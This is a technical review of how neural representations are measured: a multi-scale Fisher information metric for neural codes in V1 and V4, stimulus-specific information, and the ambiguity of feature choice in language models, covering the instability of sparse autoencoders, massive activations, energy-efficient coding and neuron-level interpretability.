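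The problem arises even with a single neuron. Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.05. One possible tuning curve rises steadily, f(x) = x, and another peaks in the middle, f(x) = 1 − |x|. Both have slopes of magnitude 1 except at the peak, so their Fisher information is the same. But the rising curve carries about 3.3 bits and the peaked curve about 2.4, because the peaked curve gives the same response to x and −x. By the Fisher metric, the stimuli −0.5 and 0.5 are 20 noise standard deviations apart for both curves, although a neuron with the peaked curve responds to them identically.

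### Blurring the stimulus

Azeglio and colleagues still use Čencov's theorem, but they apply it to the rate at which distances shrink as the stimulus becomes blurred, rather than to the distances themselves.

1. Add normal noise of variance t to every stimulus variable, x_t = x + √t z. The larger t is, the larger the differences that the blur hides.
2. Let G be the unknown metric, and average it over the stimuli that the blur has made indistinguishable from x. Require this average to shrink as the blur increases.
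3. Require the rate of shrinking, at the start of the blur, to depend only on the response distribution near x. A tiny blur mixes only near neighbours, so it has no effect on how well the responses separate distant stimuli.
4. Require the rate not to change when we rewrite the responses without losing information.
5. By Čencov's theorem, the rate is then proportional to the Fisher information. The same argument applies to a stimulus that is already blurred, with J_t, the Fisher information about x_t, in place of J.
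6. Require all distances to be zero if the responses don't depend on the stimulus. Under unlimited blur they no longer do, which gives an end point from which to work back to t = 0.

The solution, up to an overall scale, is

G(x) = ∫₀^∞ (average of J_t over the blurred versions of x) dt.

Azeglio and colleagues call G the multi-scale Fisher information matrix. It includes how well the neurons separate neighbouring stimuli at small t and whole regions of stimulus space at large t. G also depends on which stimuli are common, because the response to a blurred stimulus depends on which original stimuli could have produced the blurred one.

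They state that normal noise is the only blur that treats all positions and directions alike and for which two blurs in a row equal one larger blur. Strictly, Cauchy noise, which has many more extreme values, also has these properties. The third step rules it out, because even a slight Cauchy blur sometimes mixes stimuli that are far apart.

The link with mutual information is

I(x;r) = ½ × average of Tr G(x), in nats,

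where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, had already proved the identity behind it. As the blur grows, the information that the responses carry about the blurred stimulus falls from I(x;r) to zero, so I(x;r) equals the sum of all the losses along the way. De Bruijn's identity, a classical result about adding normal noise, gives the rate of loss at each t as half the average trace of J_t.

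In the example of the two tuning curves, the average of G is 4.6 for the rising curve and 3.3 for the peaked one, so G partly reflects a difference that the Fisher metric does not. The distance between −0.5 and 0.5 is the length of a path through all the stimuli in between. For the peaked curve, this length is greater than zero even though the responses at the two ends are identical and the distance between average responses is therefore zero. G thus describes how much information small changes of the stimulus contribute, but it can overstate how well the neurons separate two stimuli that are far apart.

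### Estimating the metric for photographs

A photograph of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 variables, so nobody can calculate J_t by summing over all possible images. Azeglio and colleagues estimate it with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. Their network also receives the neurons' responses.

1. Add noise of variance t to the photograph.
2. Draw two independent responses, r and r′, that the neurons might give to an image that looks like this one after the noise.
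3. Let the network guess the clean image twice, once from the noisy image and r, and once from the noisy image and r′.
4. Take the difference between the two guesses. The Fisher information in any direction of pixel space is the average squared difference in that direction, divided by 2t².
5. Repeat this for 24 noise levels, with 200 samples at each, and add up the results.

If the responses add no information to the noisy image, the two guesses are the same and the contribution is zero. The guesses differ most along the leading eigenvectors of G, which one can display as pictures.

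The network had about 68 million parameters and trained on 100,000 small grey photographs. No neurons had been recorded for those photographs, so an encoding model, which predicts the neurons' responses from an image, supplied artificial responses with realistic noise. In the second step, sampling the clean images behind a noisy one takes too long, so the researchers use a shortcut and give the encoding model only the network's single best guess. With strong blur, this makes the responses vary too little. They argue that such blur contributes little to G, and that different encoding models give similar results. But every model used the same shortcut, so comparing their results would not reveal an error common to all of them.

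The size of G is less certain than its directions. An earlier form of the estimator, which compares a guess made with the responses to one made without them, should give the same answer, but the two estimates of the leading eigenvalue typically differed by a factor of about ten, and the factor varied from image to image. Azeglio and colleagues prefer the newer form because errors common to its two guesses cancel and its estimates vary less when repeated.

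### Edges in V1, broader patterns in V4

The recordings come from a public data set by Paolo Papale and co-workers, in which an awake macaque looked at 22,248 photographs. Azeglio and colleagues used the 50 most reliable units in each area, where a unit is an electrode that picks up the spikes of several nearby cells. Their encoding model used the early layers of Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and they fitted only a small set of weights for each unit. On new images, the predicted and recorded responses had an average correlation of 0.75 in V1 and 0.71 in V4, or about 80% of the maximum that noise in the recordings allows. The models for both areas used the same network layer, so any difference between them must come from the fitted weights.

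In V1, the leading directions of G were small, edge-like patterns, while in V4 they were broader and spread over more of the image. This fits the usual view of the two areas. The leading directions of the Fisher metric looked like fine-grained noise in both areas.

The researchers then fitted a second network, ResNet-50, which predicted the responses about as well (0.78 and 0.70). For each of 200 test images, they compared the leading directions of two metrics using the average squared cosine of the angles between them. This average is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

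| Metric | Which pair agrees more closely |
|---|---|
| Multi-scale metric G | Two different networks fitted to the same area |
| Fisher metric J | The same network fitted to two different areas |

The Fisher directions therefore reflect the choice of network more than the choice of brain area, while the directions of G reflect the brain area more than the network. A second measure of similarity, which also accounts for the eigenvalues, gave the same result. When the researchers gradually changed an image along the two leading directions of G, G itself changed smoothly and in much the same way for both networks, while the Fisher metric changed abruptly and differently for each.

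A simpler encoding model had leading Fisher directions that looked sensible because they resembled edges. Its front end had 12 fixed parameters based on known physiology, compared with about 173,000 in the part of Inception that the study used. But its correlations with the recordings were only 0.20 and 0.13.

### Why the Fisher directions look like noise

An encoding model is trained on photographs, which vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and very little in others. Where the photographs vary little, the model can be extremely sensitive to changes without fitting the data any worse, and the Fisher metric includes this sensitivity at full weight.

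A simple case shows how G avoids the problem. Suppose the stimulus x is normally distributed with variance a, and the response is x plus normal noise of variance s. The blurred stimulus x_t has variance a + t. Given x_t, the average response is a x_t/(a + t), and its variance is s + at/(a + t), because the original stimulus is uncertain too. The Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

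J_t = [a/(a + t)]² / [s + at/(a + t)].

This doesn't depend on the stimulus, so no averaging is necessary, and the integral over all t is

G = ln(1 + a/s).

Half of this is the standard formula for the mutual information in nats, as expected. Without blur, the Fisher information is 1/s, which doesn't depend on a. If a stimulus has several independent variables, each with its own response, each variable has its own G of this form. The table compares two such directions in an imaginary set of photographs.

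| | Direction that varies a lot | Direction that hardly varies |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus variance a | 100 | 0.01 |
| Noise variance s | 10 | 0.1 |
| Fisher information, 1/s | 0.1 | 10 |
| G = ln(1 + a/s) | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Fisher information after rescaling each direction to variance 1, a/s | 10 | 0.1 |

The Fisher metric ranks the direction that hardly varies first, and G ranks it last. The Fisher metric for whitened images (bottom row) also ranks it last, so whitening, a common first step in image analysis, is enough to reverse the Fisher ranking in this example. Azeglio and colleagues computed the Fisher metric in ordinary pixel coordinates. Some of G's advantage in their experiment may therefore come from taking the statistics of photographs into account, which a Fisher metric for whitened images would also do. Comparing G with that metric would show how much the sum over all levels of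 blur adds.

Image statistics can't explain all of the agreement between networks. The photographs had the same statistics for V1 and V4, yet the directions of G matched better within an area than between areas. This is good evidence that the recordings constrain G once the coordinates are fixed. It doesn't show which coordinates to use, because G was expressed in pixel coordinates for both networks and both areas.

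### Changing the coordinates of the stimulus

Whether a blur is equal in every direction depends on the coordinates, because stretching one axis makes an equal blur unequal. Azeglio and colleagues acknowledge in their derivation that the blur would have to change with the coordinates for the metric to be independent of them, and that they work throughout in coordinates where the blur is equal in all directions.

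In the simple case above, suppose that we multiply both the stimulus and the response by a constant c. Both variances grow by a factor of c², so a/s stays the same and so does G. But two stimuli that were d apart are now cd apart, and the distance between them, √G times their separation, grows by the factor c. (Rescaling the response along with the stimulus only keeps the formula simple. By the fourth step of the derivation, the units of the response make no difference.)

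Let x be the position of a spot of light, with a and s both equal to 1 square centimetre, and take two spots 2 cm apart.

| Unit of position | G | Distance by G | Fisher information | Distance by Fisher metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 0.69 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Millimetres | 0.69 | 16.7 | 0.01 | 2 |

This alone would not matter, because the derivation leaves the overall scale of G open. It matters when the stimulus has two variables and we change the units of only one. Suppose the spot also has a brightness, with its own independent response and variances that are both 1 in the chosen unit of brightness. With position in centimetres, moving the spot by 1 cm has length 0.83 and changing its brightness by 2 units has length 1.7, so the brightness change is larger. With position in millimetres and the same blur for every variable, the same movement has length 8.3, so the movement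 is larger. The spot, the neurons and the mutual information are the same in both cases, and no overall scale for G can make the two cases agree on which change is larger.

The metric is therefore unique only after someone has chosen the stimulus coordinates. Shifting, rotating or reflecting those coordinates leaves the blur unchanged, so the metric stays the same. Stretching one axis or bending the space gives a different metric that meets the same requirements in the new coordinates. Both metrics satisfy the identity with mutual information, because the identity holds whichever coordinates the blur uses.

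For photographs, the choice is again between the camera's pixel values, brightness and the logarithm of brightness. If the blur is equal in logarithmic units, dark pixels have less blur in brightness than bright ones, so the same change in brightness would tend to count for more in the dark parts of a picture.

### The information about a single stimulus

A related dispute is over how much each stimulus contributes to mutual information, and the answer depends heavily on which principle one starts from. Because mutual information is an average over stimuli, researchers look for a function i(x) whose average over all stimuli is I(x;r), but infinitely many functions meet this condition.

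Kostal and D'Onofrio (2018), in *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint on the form of stimulus-specific information*, use a model of a nerve fibre from a cat's ear to demonstrate the problem. One popular measure is the entropy of all responses minus the entropy of the responses to x. Replacing the firing rate r with 1/r loses no information, but it made this measure rise instead of fall between 40 and 60 decibels, so the least informative sound became roughly the most informative. They therefore require i(x) to stay the same under any smooth invertible relabelling of the stimulus or the response. They prove that, within a broad class of formulas, the only measure that meets this requirement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses to x and the responses to all stimuli together.

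Laquitaine and colleagues set other requirements for the contribution of a stimulus. It should never be negative, the contributions of two responses should add up, and it should be local, so that a change in how the neurons respond to one stimulus has almost no effect on the contribution of a very different stimulus. The Kullback–Leibler measure isn't local, because the pooled responses in its formula depend on every stimulus. Their own measure, ½ Tr G(x), meets all the requirements. They point out that no measure can be both local and independent of the stimulus coordinates.

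For a standard normal stimulus and noise of variance 1, the two measures divide the same half bit very differently.

| Stimulus x | Kullback–Leibler measure, bits | Local measure, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Average over all stimuli | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A rare stimulus contributes more under the first measure because it evokes an unusual response. All stimuli contribute equally under the second, local measure, because a small change in x shifts the decoder's posterior by the same amount everywhere. If stimuli instead cluster around −1 and 1, the local measure is highest near 0, where a small change in x can shift the posterior from one cluster to the other. The two measures quantify different things, and mutual information can't determine which one to use.

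Laquitaine and colleagues haven't proved that theirs is the only measure that meets their requirements. They also split an image's contribution among its pixels by giving each pixel half of its diagonal entry in G. In a simulation with 49 neurons and handwritten digits, most of the information lay along the edges of the strokes, while the Fisher information formed blobs where the neurons were most sensitive. This split depends on the axes as well. Replacing two pixels with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, preserves the image's total but changes how much of it is assigned to each variable.

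### Are there natural coordinates?

The metric could still be unique in practice if some coordinates are better than others for reasons unrelated to G. Perception offers one candidate. *Stimulus reference frame and neural coding precision* (Kostal, 2016) starts from the observation that Fisher information, plotted against the stimulus, can take almost any shape depending on the units. For the auditory nerve, it rises with the loudness of a tone in decibels but falls with loudness in pascals. A researcher could use the first curve to argue that the nerve encodes loud tones more precisely, or the second to argue that it encodes quiet ones more precisely.

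Kostal proposes using the integral of √J between two stimuli as the scale because it doesn't change with the units. Fisher information, J, is constant on this scale, and if the brain decodes the responses almost perfectly, equal steps are also equally noticeable. Kostal calls this the psychophysical scale, and a recent talk, *The role of stimulus parameterization in neural information and coding accuracy*, again discusses it as a candidate scale.

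In the example of the spot of light, one unit on this scale is one standard deviation of the noise, or 1 cm. Converting to this scale before blurring gives a distance of 1.7 between the two spots, whether the original measurements were in centimetres or millimetres. The noise in brightness also sets the scale for brightness, so comparing a movement with a change in brightness no longer depends on the experimenter's units.

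This works well for a single variable, or for several that the neurons encode independently, but it doesn't extend easily to photographs. With 50 neurons and 4,096 pixels, the Fisher information is zero in at least 4,046 independent directions, so it provides no scale for them. Even in the other directions, the Fisher metric is usually curved, like the surface of the Earth, and no choice of coordinates can make a curved metric constant everywhere. The scale also depends on which neurons the electrodes happen to reach.

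Another argument for using pixel values is that blur of equal size in every pixel resembles the noise of a camera sensor and treats all parts of the image alike. A retina, however, adapts to brightness and responds to contrast, so choosing between pixel values and their logarithms requires evidence from outside the metric.

Judgements of similarity could give a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Azeglio and colleagues cite work by Guy Ohayon and co-workers in which distances derived from the statistics of images alone predicted human judgements of how different two images look. They expect their own metric to constrain perception too, because its distances can only shrink as information passes between stages of processing. One could compute G with the blur in pixel values and again with the blur in logarithms, then compare both sets of distances with what people or monkeys report. If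 one set matched the reports clearly better, that would be a reason to prefer its coordinates for vision, but the comparison would have to be repeated for sounds or smells.

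## Activations of language models: using sparsity, energy cost or single neurons

Pixels give photographs an obvious set of starting coordinates, but nobody has such a list of variables for the meaning of a text, so researchers who study language models look for features in the model's own activity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many experiments still use, has 768 activations per token in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

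Language models are far easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit without measurement noise, run as much text as they like through the model and set any activation to any value. The choice of features is still ambiguous, so poor recordings can't be the reason.

### Three phrases, two descriptions

Put the activations into a matrix X with one column per token. Most methods assume that each column is a weighted sum of a set of feature directions, X = AS. The columns of A are the directions, and S holds the strength of each feature for each token. As Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, point out, any invertible matrix B gives another pair that fits equally well:

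AS = (AB)(B⁻¹S).

The new strengths, B⁻¹S, are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones, so they carry the same information about the activations, the text and any other variable.

Here is an invented example with two units and three phrases.

| Phrase | Activations | Strengths of "blue" (2, 1) and "square" (1, 2) | Strengths of "blue square" (3, 3) and "blue rather than square" (1, −1) |
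|---|---|---|---|
| a blue coat | (2, 1) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| a grey square | (1, 2) | 0 and 1 | ½ and −½ |
| a blue square | (3, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, so a method needs an additional preference to choose between them. The most popular is sparsity, a preference for having only a few features active at a time. If the three phrases are equally common, "blue" and "square" are the sparser pair, with four nonzero strengths in total compared with five for the other pair. But if more than half of the phrases are about blue squares, "blue square" and "blue rather than square" need fewer on average. The choice of features therefore depends on how often "blue" and "square" occur together in the text, even though the activations for each phrase are the same.

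### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns A and S together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The vector f contains the feature strengths, the function σ keeps them nonnegative, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training minimises

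‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for dense f).

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for sparsity. In the oldest version, the penalty is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty. A newer version, TopK, instead of using a penalty, keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. In both, the directions normally have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

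An SAE usually has many more features than the model has units, for instance 16,384 features for 768 units. The features' directions together are called a dictionary. Because there are more directions than units, even a fixed dictionary allows many exact descriptions of the same activations, so sparsity is also needed as a criterion for choosing among them.

The researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, and this choice affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for every object. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active for every object. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but "blue square" is hardly a more basic feature than "blue".

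Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moving features between them. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features whose directions were far from every direction in the smaller SAE tended to have this effect. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, but the researchers could swap them in for similar features of that SAE. SAEs of different sizes therefore differ partly in how much information they retain and partly in how they divide up the same information.

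They also trained SAEs on the dictionary's feature directions. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts they labeled scientist, Germany and famous person, among others. They concluded that no single dictionary size is correct, and suggested trying several and choosing the most useful one for the task.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Even with the size fixed, the dictionary depends on the SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights.

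Since the order of the features is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose first paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize their average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Although this test is lenient, accepting directions up to about 46° apart, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, from different random seeds, shared only 30%.

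Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima, so training stops in a different one depending on where it starts.

A feature that appears in only one of the two SAE dictionaries can still look convincing to someone who has only that dictionary. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched with it in the other dictionary had an almost unrelated direction.

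### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report higher reproducibility. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in 5% or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the model, layer and dictionary size were different, and a match required similarity only between decoder directions.

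The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the stable ones still did far more damage. Descriptions of unstable features mostly mentioned surface patterns such as fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

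The unstable features also recur as a group, in that the subspace they span in one run approximates the one they span in another well. To see how this could arise, the team built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The data determined the plane but not the directions within it, as happened with pairs of visual filters. But in GPT-2 itself, the unstable features span the equivalent of about 60% of all dimensions. Two subspaces that large overlap considerably whatever directions they contain, so the agreement is less informative than it would be for a plane.

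The training method makes a large difference. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
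| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

In this table, the more stable dictionaries reconstruct the activations less accurately. But the team avoided most of this loss of accuracy by pooling features from several runs, removing duplicates, keeping the features most likely to recur and training the result briefly. Other proposals tie the directions to typical examples in the data, or order the features so that the first few must reconstruct as much as possible on their own. Training for longer helps only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

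A feature that recurs in every run is a reliable product of the data and the training method. But every run favors sparsity, just as all the rats' hippocampal embeddings used the same kind of labels, so agreement between runs can't show that favoring sparsity was right. Checking for agreement can still expose features that have no basis in the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatic descriptions still scored well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistical methods detected apparent signs of social emotion. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

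### Why the most important features can be the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception to the rule that stable features matter more. They set each feature to zero and ranked the features by how much worse the model then predicted text. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, importance and stability were weakly positively correlated, as expected, so the pattern reversed only among the top-ranked features, which researchers are most likely to look at.

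The cause is a few enormous activations that many language models produce on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can represent this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out.

In two dimensions, let the dominant direction be the first axis, and suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the point (12, 0). One feature along the axis needs a strength of 12. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) need strengths of 10 each, and their sum is also (12, 0). TopK limits only the number of active features, so if it allows two, both solutions satisfy it equally well, and training runs with different seeds learn different sets of features. The L1 penalty is proportional to the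 sum of the strengths, so it is lower for the single feature (12) than for the pair (20). When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

The example also shows how switching off a feature can mislead. If we remove the first of the two slanted features, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8). This halves the signal, but it also adds an error of −8 in a direction where the true activation was zero. Delisle and Tan removed these two parts separately in four models. Removing only the part outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage. The features seemed important mainly because the SAE had made parts of them cancel out, and removing one feature stopped the cancellation.

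A single dominant direction can also inflate variance explained, the usual measure of SAE quality. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the recurrence of the top 50 features across seeds to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But recurrence for whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%, so large activations explain only part of the dependence on the seed.

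### Nonnegative activity at the lowest energy cost

Dorrell and colleagues choose among factorisations by a different preference, which comes from biology. Spikes and synapses use energy, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Let y be the quantities that a population has to convey, z its firing rates and W the weights with which a linear decoder reads them. The simplest form of their problem is to minimise

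average of ‖z‖² + λ‖W‖², subject to Wz = y and z ≥ 0,

where ‖ ‖² is a sum of squares and λ sets the cost of synapses relative to that of firing.

Without the condition z ≥ 0, the two sums of squares would not favor any rotation of the firing rates over another. If we rotate the firing rates and apply the reverse rotation in the decoder, the output and both sums stay the same. But a rotation can make some firing rates negative, and the neurons then need a higher baseline to stay above zero, which uses more energy.

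Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are each uniform between 0 and 1. If one neuron encodes each source, the average energy, ‖z‖², is 0.67. If we rotate by 45°, one neuron encodes (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other (s₂ − s₁)/√2. The second neuron's activity would fall as low as −0.71, so it needs a baseline of 0.71 to stay nonnegative. This raises the average energy to 1.17, so the population that keeps the sources separate uses less energy.

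This result depends on which combinations of source values occur. The two sources above fill a square. If they filled a diamond instead, so that extreme values of one never occurred with extreme values of the other, the neurons that used the least energy would encode mixtures. Earlier work by the same group proved that the optimal neurons recover the sources when their combined range is "sufficiently rectangular". Independent component analysis also distinguishes a square from a diamond, but it tests for dependence, whereas here the two shapes differ in the energy needed to keep every rate above zero.

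The group used this theory to explain why, in some recordings from the entorhinal cortex, separate sets of neurons encode the animal's position and the reward, while in others the same neurons encode both. According to the theory, a task in which rewards can occur anywhere would favour separate neurons, because every combination of position and reward is possible. A task that confines rewards to certain places removes some of these combinations, and neurons that encode both can then use less energy than separate ones. The coordinates of single neurons would then reflect the animal's task as much as any fixed list of variables.

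The 2026 paper extends the theorem to sources that reach the population through an arbitrary linear mixture A, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering them. If two sources arrive along similar directions, the penalty on the weights pushes the neurons to encode them along similar directions too. This can cause sources to mix or separate when they otherwise would not. When the conditions hold, each neuron encodes either a scaled copy of one source plus a constant, or nothing. The theorem does not determine the order of the neurons or the number of copies of each source.

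Dorrell and colleagues also ask when a population's similarity matrix determines the tuning curves of its neurons. This matrix contains the dot product of the population's responses to every pair of stimuli, so rotating the responses doesn't change it. They prove that if the tuning curves are "different enough", all nonnegative populations with the optimal matrix contain the same tuning curves.

If two neurons respond to two stimuli with rates (1, 0) and (0, 1), any small rotation of the responses makes one of the rates negative. If the rates are (3, 2) and (2, 3), the tuning curves are similar, and we can rotate both responses together by up to about 34° in either direction and keep every rate positive. These rotations don't change the energy used or the similarity between the two responses, but they do change the tuning curves.

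The problem is convex when written in terms of the similarity matrix, so every local minimum is also a global one. In principle, then, an unlucky random seed can't lead to a worse solution, as it can with SAEs. In practice, minimising over such matrices is feasible only for small problems, and the paper offers a theory of what neurons should do, not a method for analysing recordings. It justifies studying single neurons only in populations that minimise this cost.

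### The network's own neurons

Neurons in most recent language models can have negative activations, so the argument from nonnegative rates does not directly apply to them. But their feedforward layers break rotational symmetry in another way, by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest such function sets negative values to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Applying the function to rotated neurons therefore gives a different result, even though mutual information is the same for all rotations of the activations.

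A coordinate system can be special to a network and still make no sense to people, which is why researchers abandoned neurons as the unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In the standard example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

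In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, and now attributes the confusing neurons of InceptionV1 to faults in its design and to weak tools. After standard improvements to the architecture that left the size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

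The parts of many apparent mixtures turn out to be related when one follows the neuron through training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. The figure therefore reflects the observer's categories as well as the neurons, as does calling a filter an edge detector.

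Other work supports the case for neurons without relying on such a count. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and that about 100 of them are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate the neuron from random text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that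 some neurons have unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its output is therefore simple to describe, even though the subjects that activate it are unrelated.

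They use this approach to answer three objections to neurons:

| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| The representation changes from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making the model get a fact wrong usually takes many neurons, but most of them represent concepts related to the fact |

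The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Shone and Dunlap count cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, so they don't count the "John" neuron, even though its inputs have little in common. A low figure means that the outputs are readable in context, not that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the results generalise and applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may be readable, but a full account of one token would be very long. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same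 expert. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

Neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed, because using them as features doesn't require training an SAE. This makes them more stable than SAE features, though partly by definition. A second language model trained from a different seed would have its own neurons, and being able to read one model's neurons doesn't tell us whether they match the other's.

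### Readable features and features the network uses

A feature is readable if a short description predicts when it is active, and used if changing it changes what the model does. In a language model, researchers can directly test functionality, the second sense of "true" distinguished at the start.

How easily a feature can be interpreted is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a given prompt when they reversed it. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to represent blue, and the researchers had to look more closely at what activated them and how they affected later layers to tell them apart.

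Such experiments show whether a direction matters for the output and whether it has the effect the description predicts. They are less useful for choosing coordinates. In the example of the three phrases, suppose we subtract the "blue" direction, (2, 1), from the activations for a blue square. The result is (1, 2), the activations for a grey square, so the model should continue as if the square were grey. In the other description, the same experiment lowers "blue square" from 1 to ½ and "blue rather than square" from 0 to −½. Both descriptions predict the same output because (1, 2) is the same point in both.

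The two descriptions differ only in which experiment changes one feature and leaves the other alone. In a brain, the available electrodes partly determine which experiment that is. In a language model, a researcher can move the activations in any direction, so the equipment doesn't favour any set of coordinates. One could prefer features that can be changed separately with simple effects, but the extra assumption is then what counts as "simple". The experimenter also has to check the resulting activations, because a change can produce a combination that never occurs in normal operation, as with the slanted features of Delisle and Tan.

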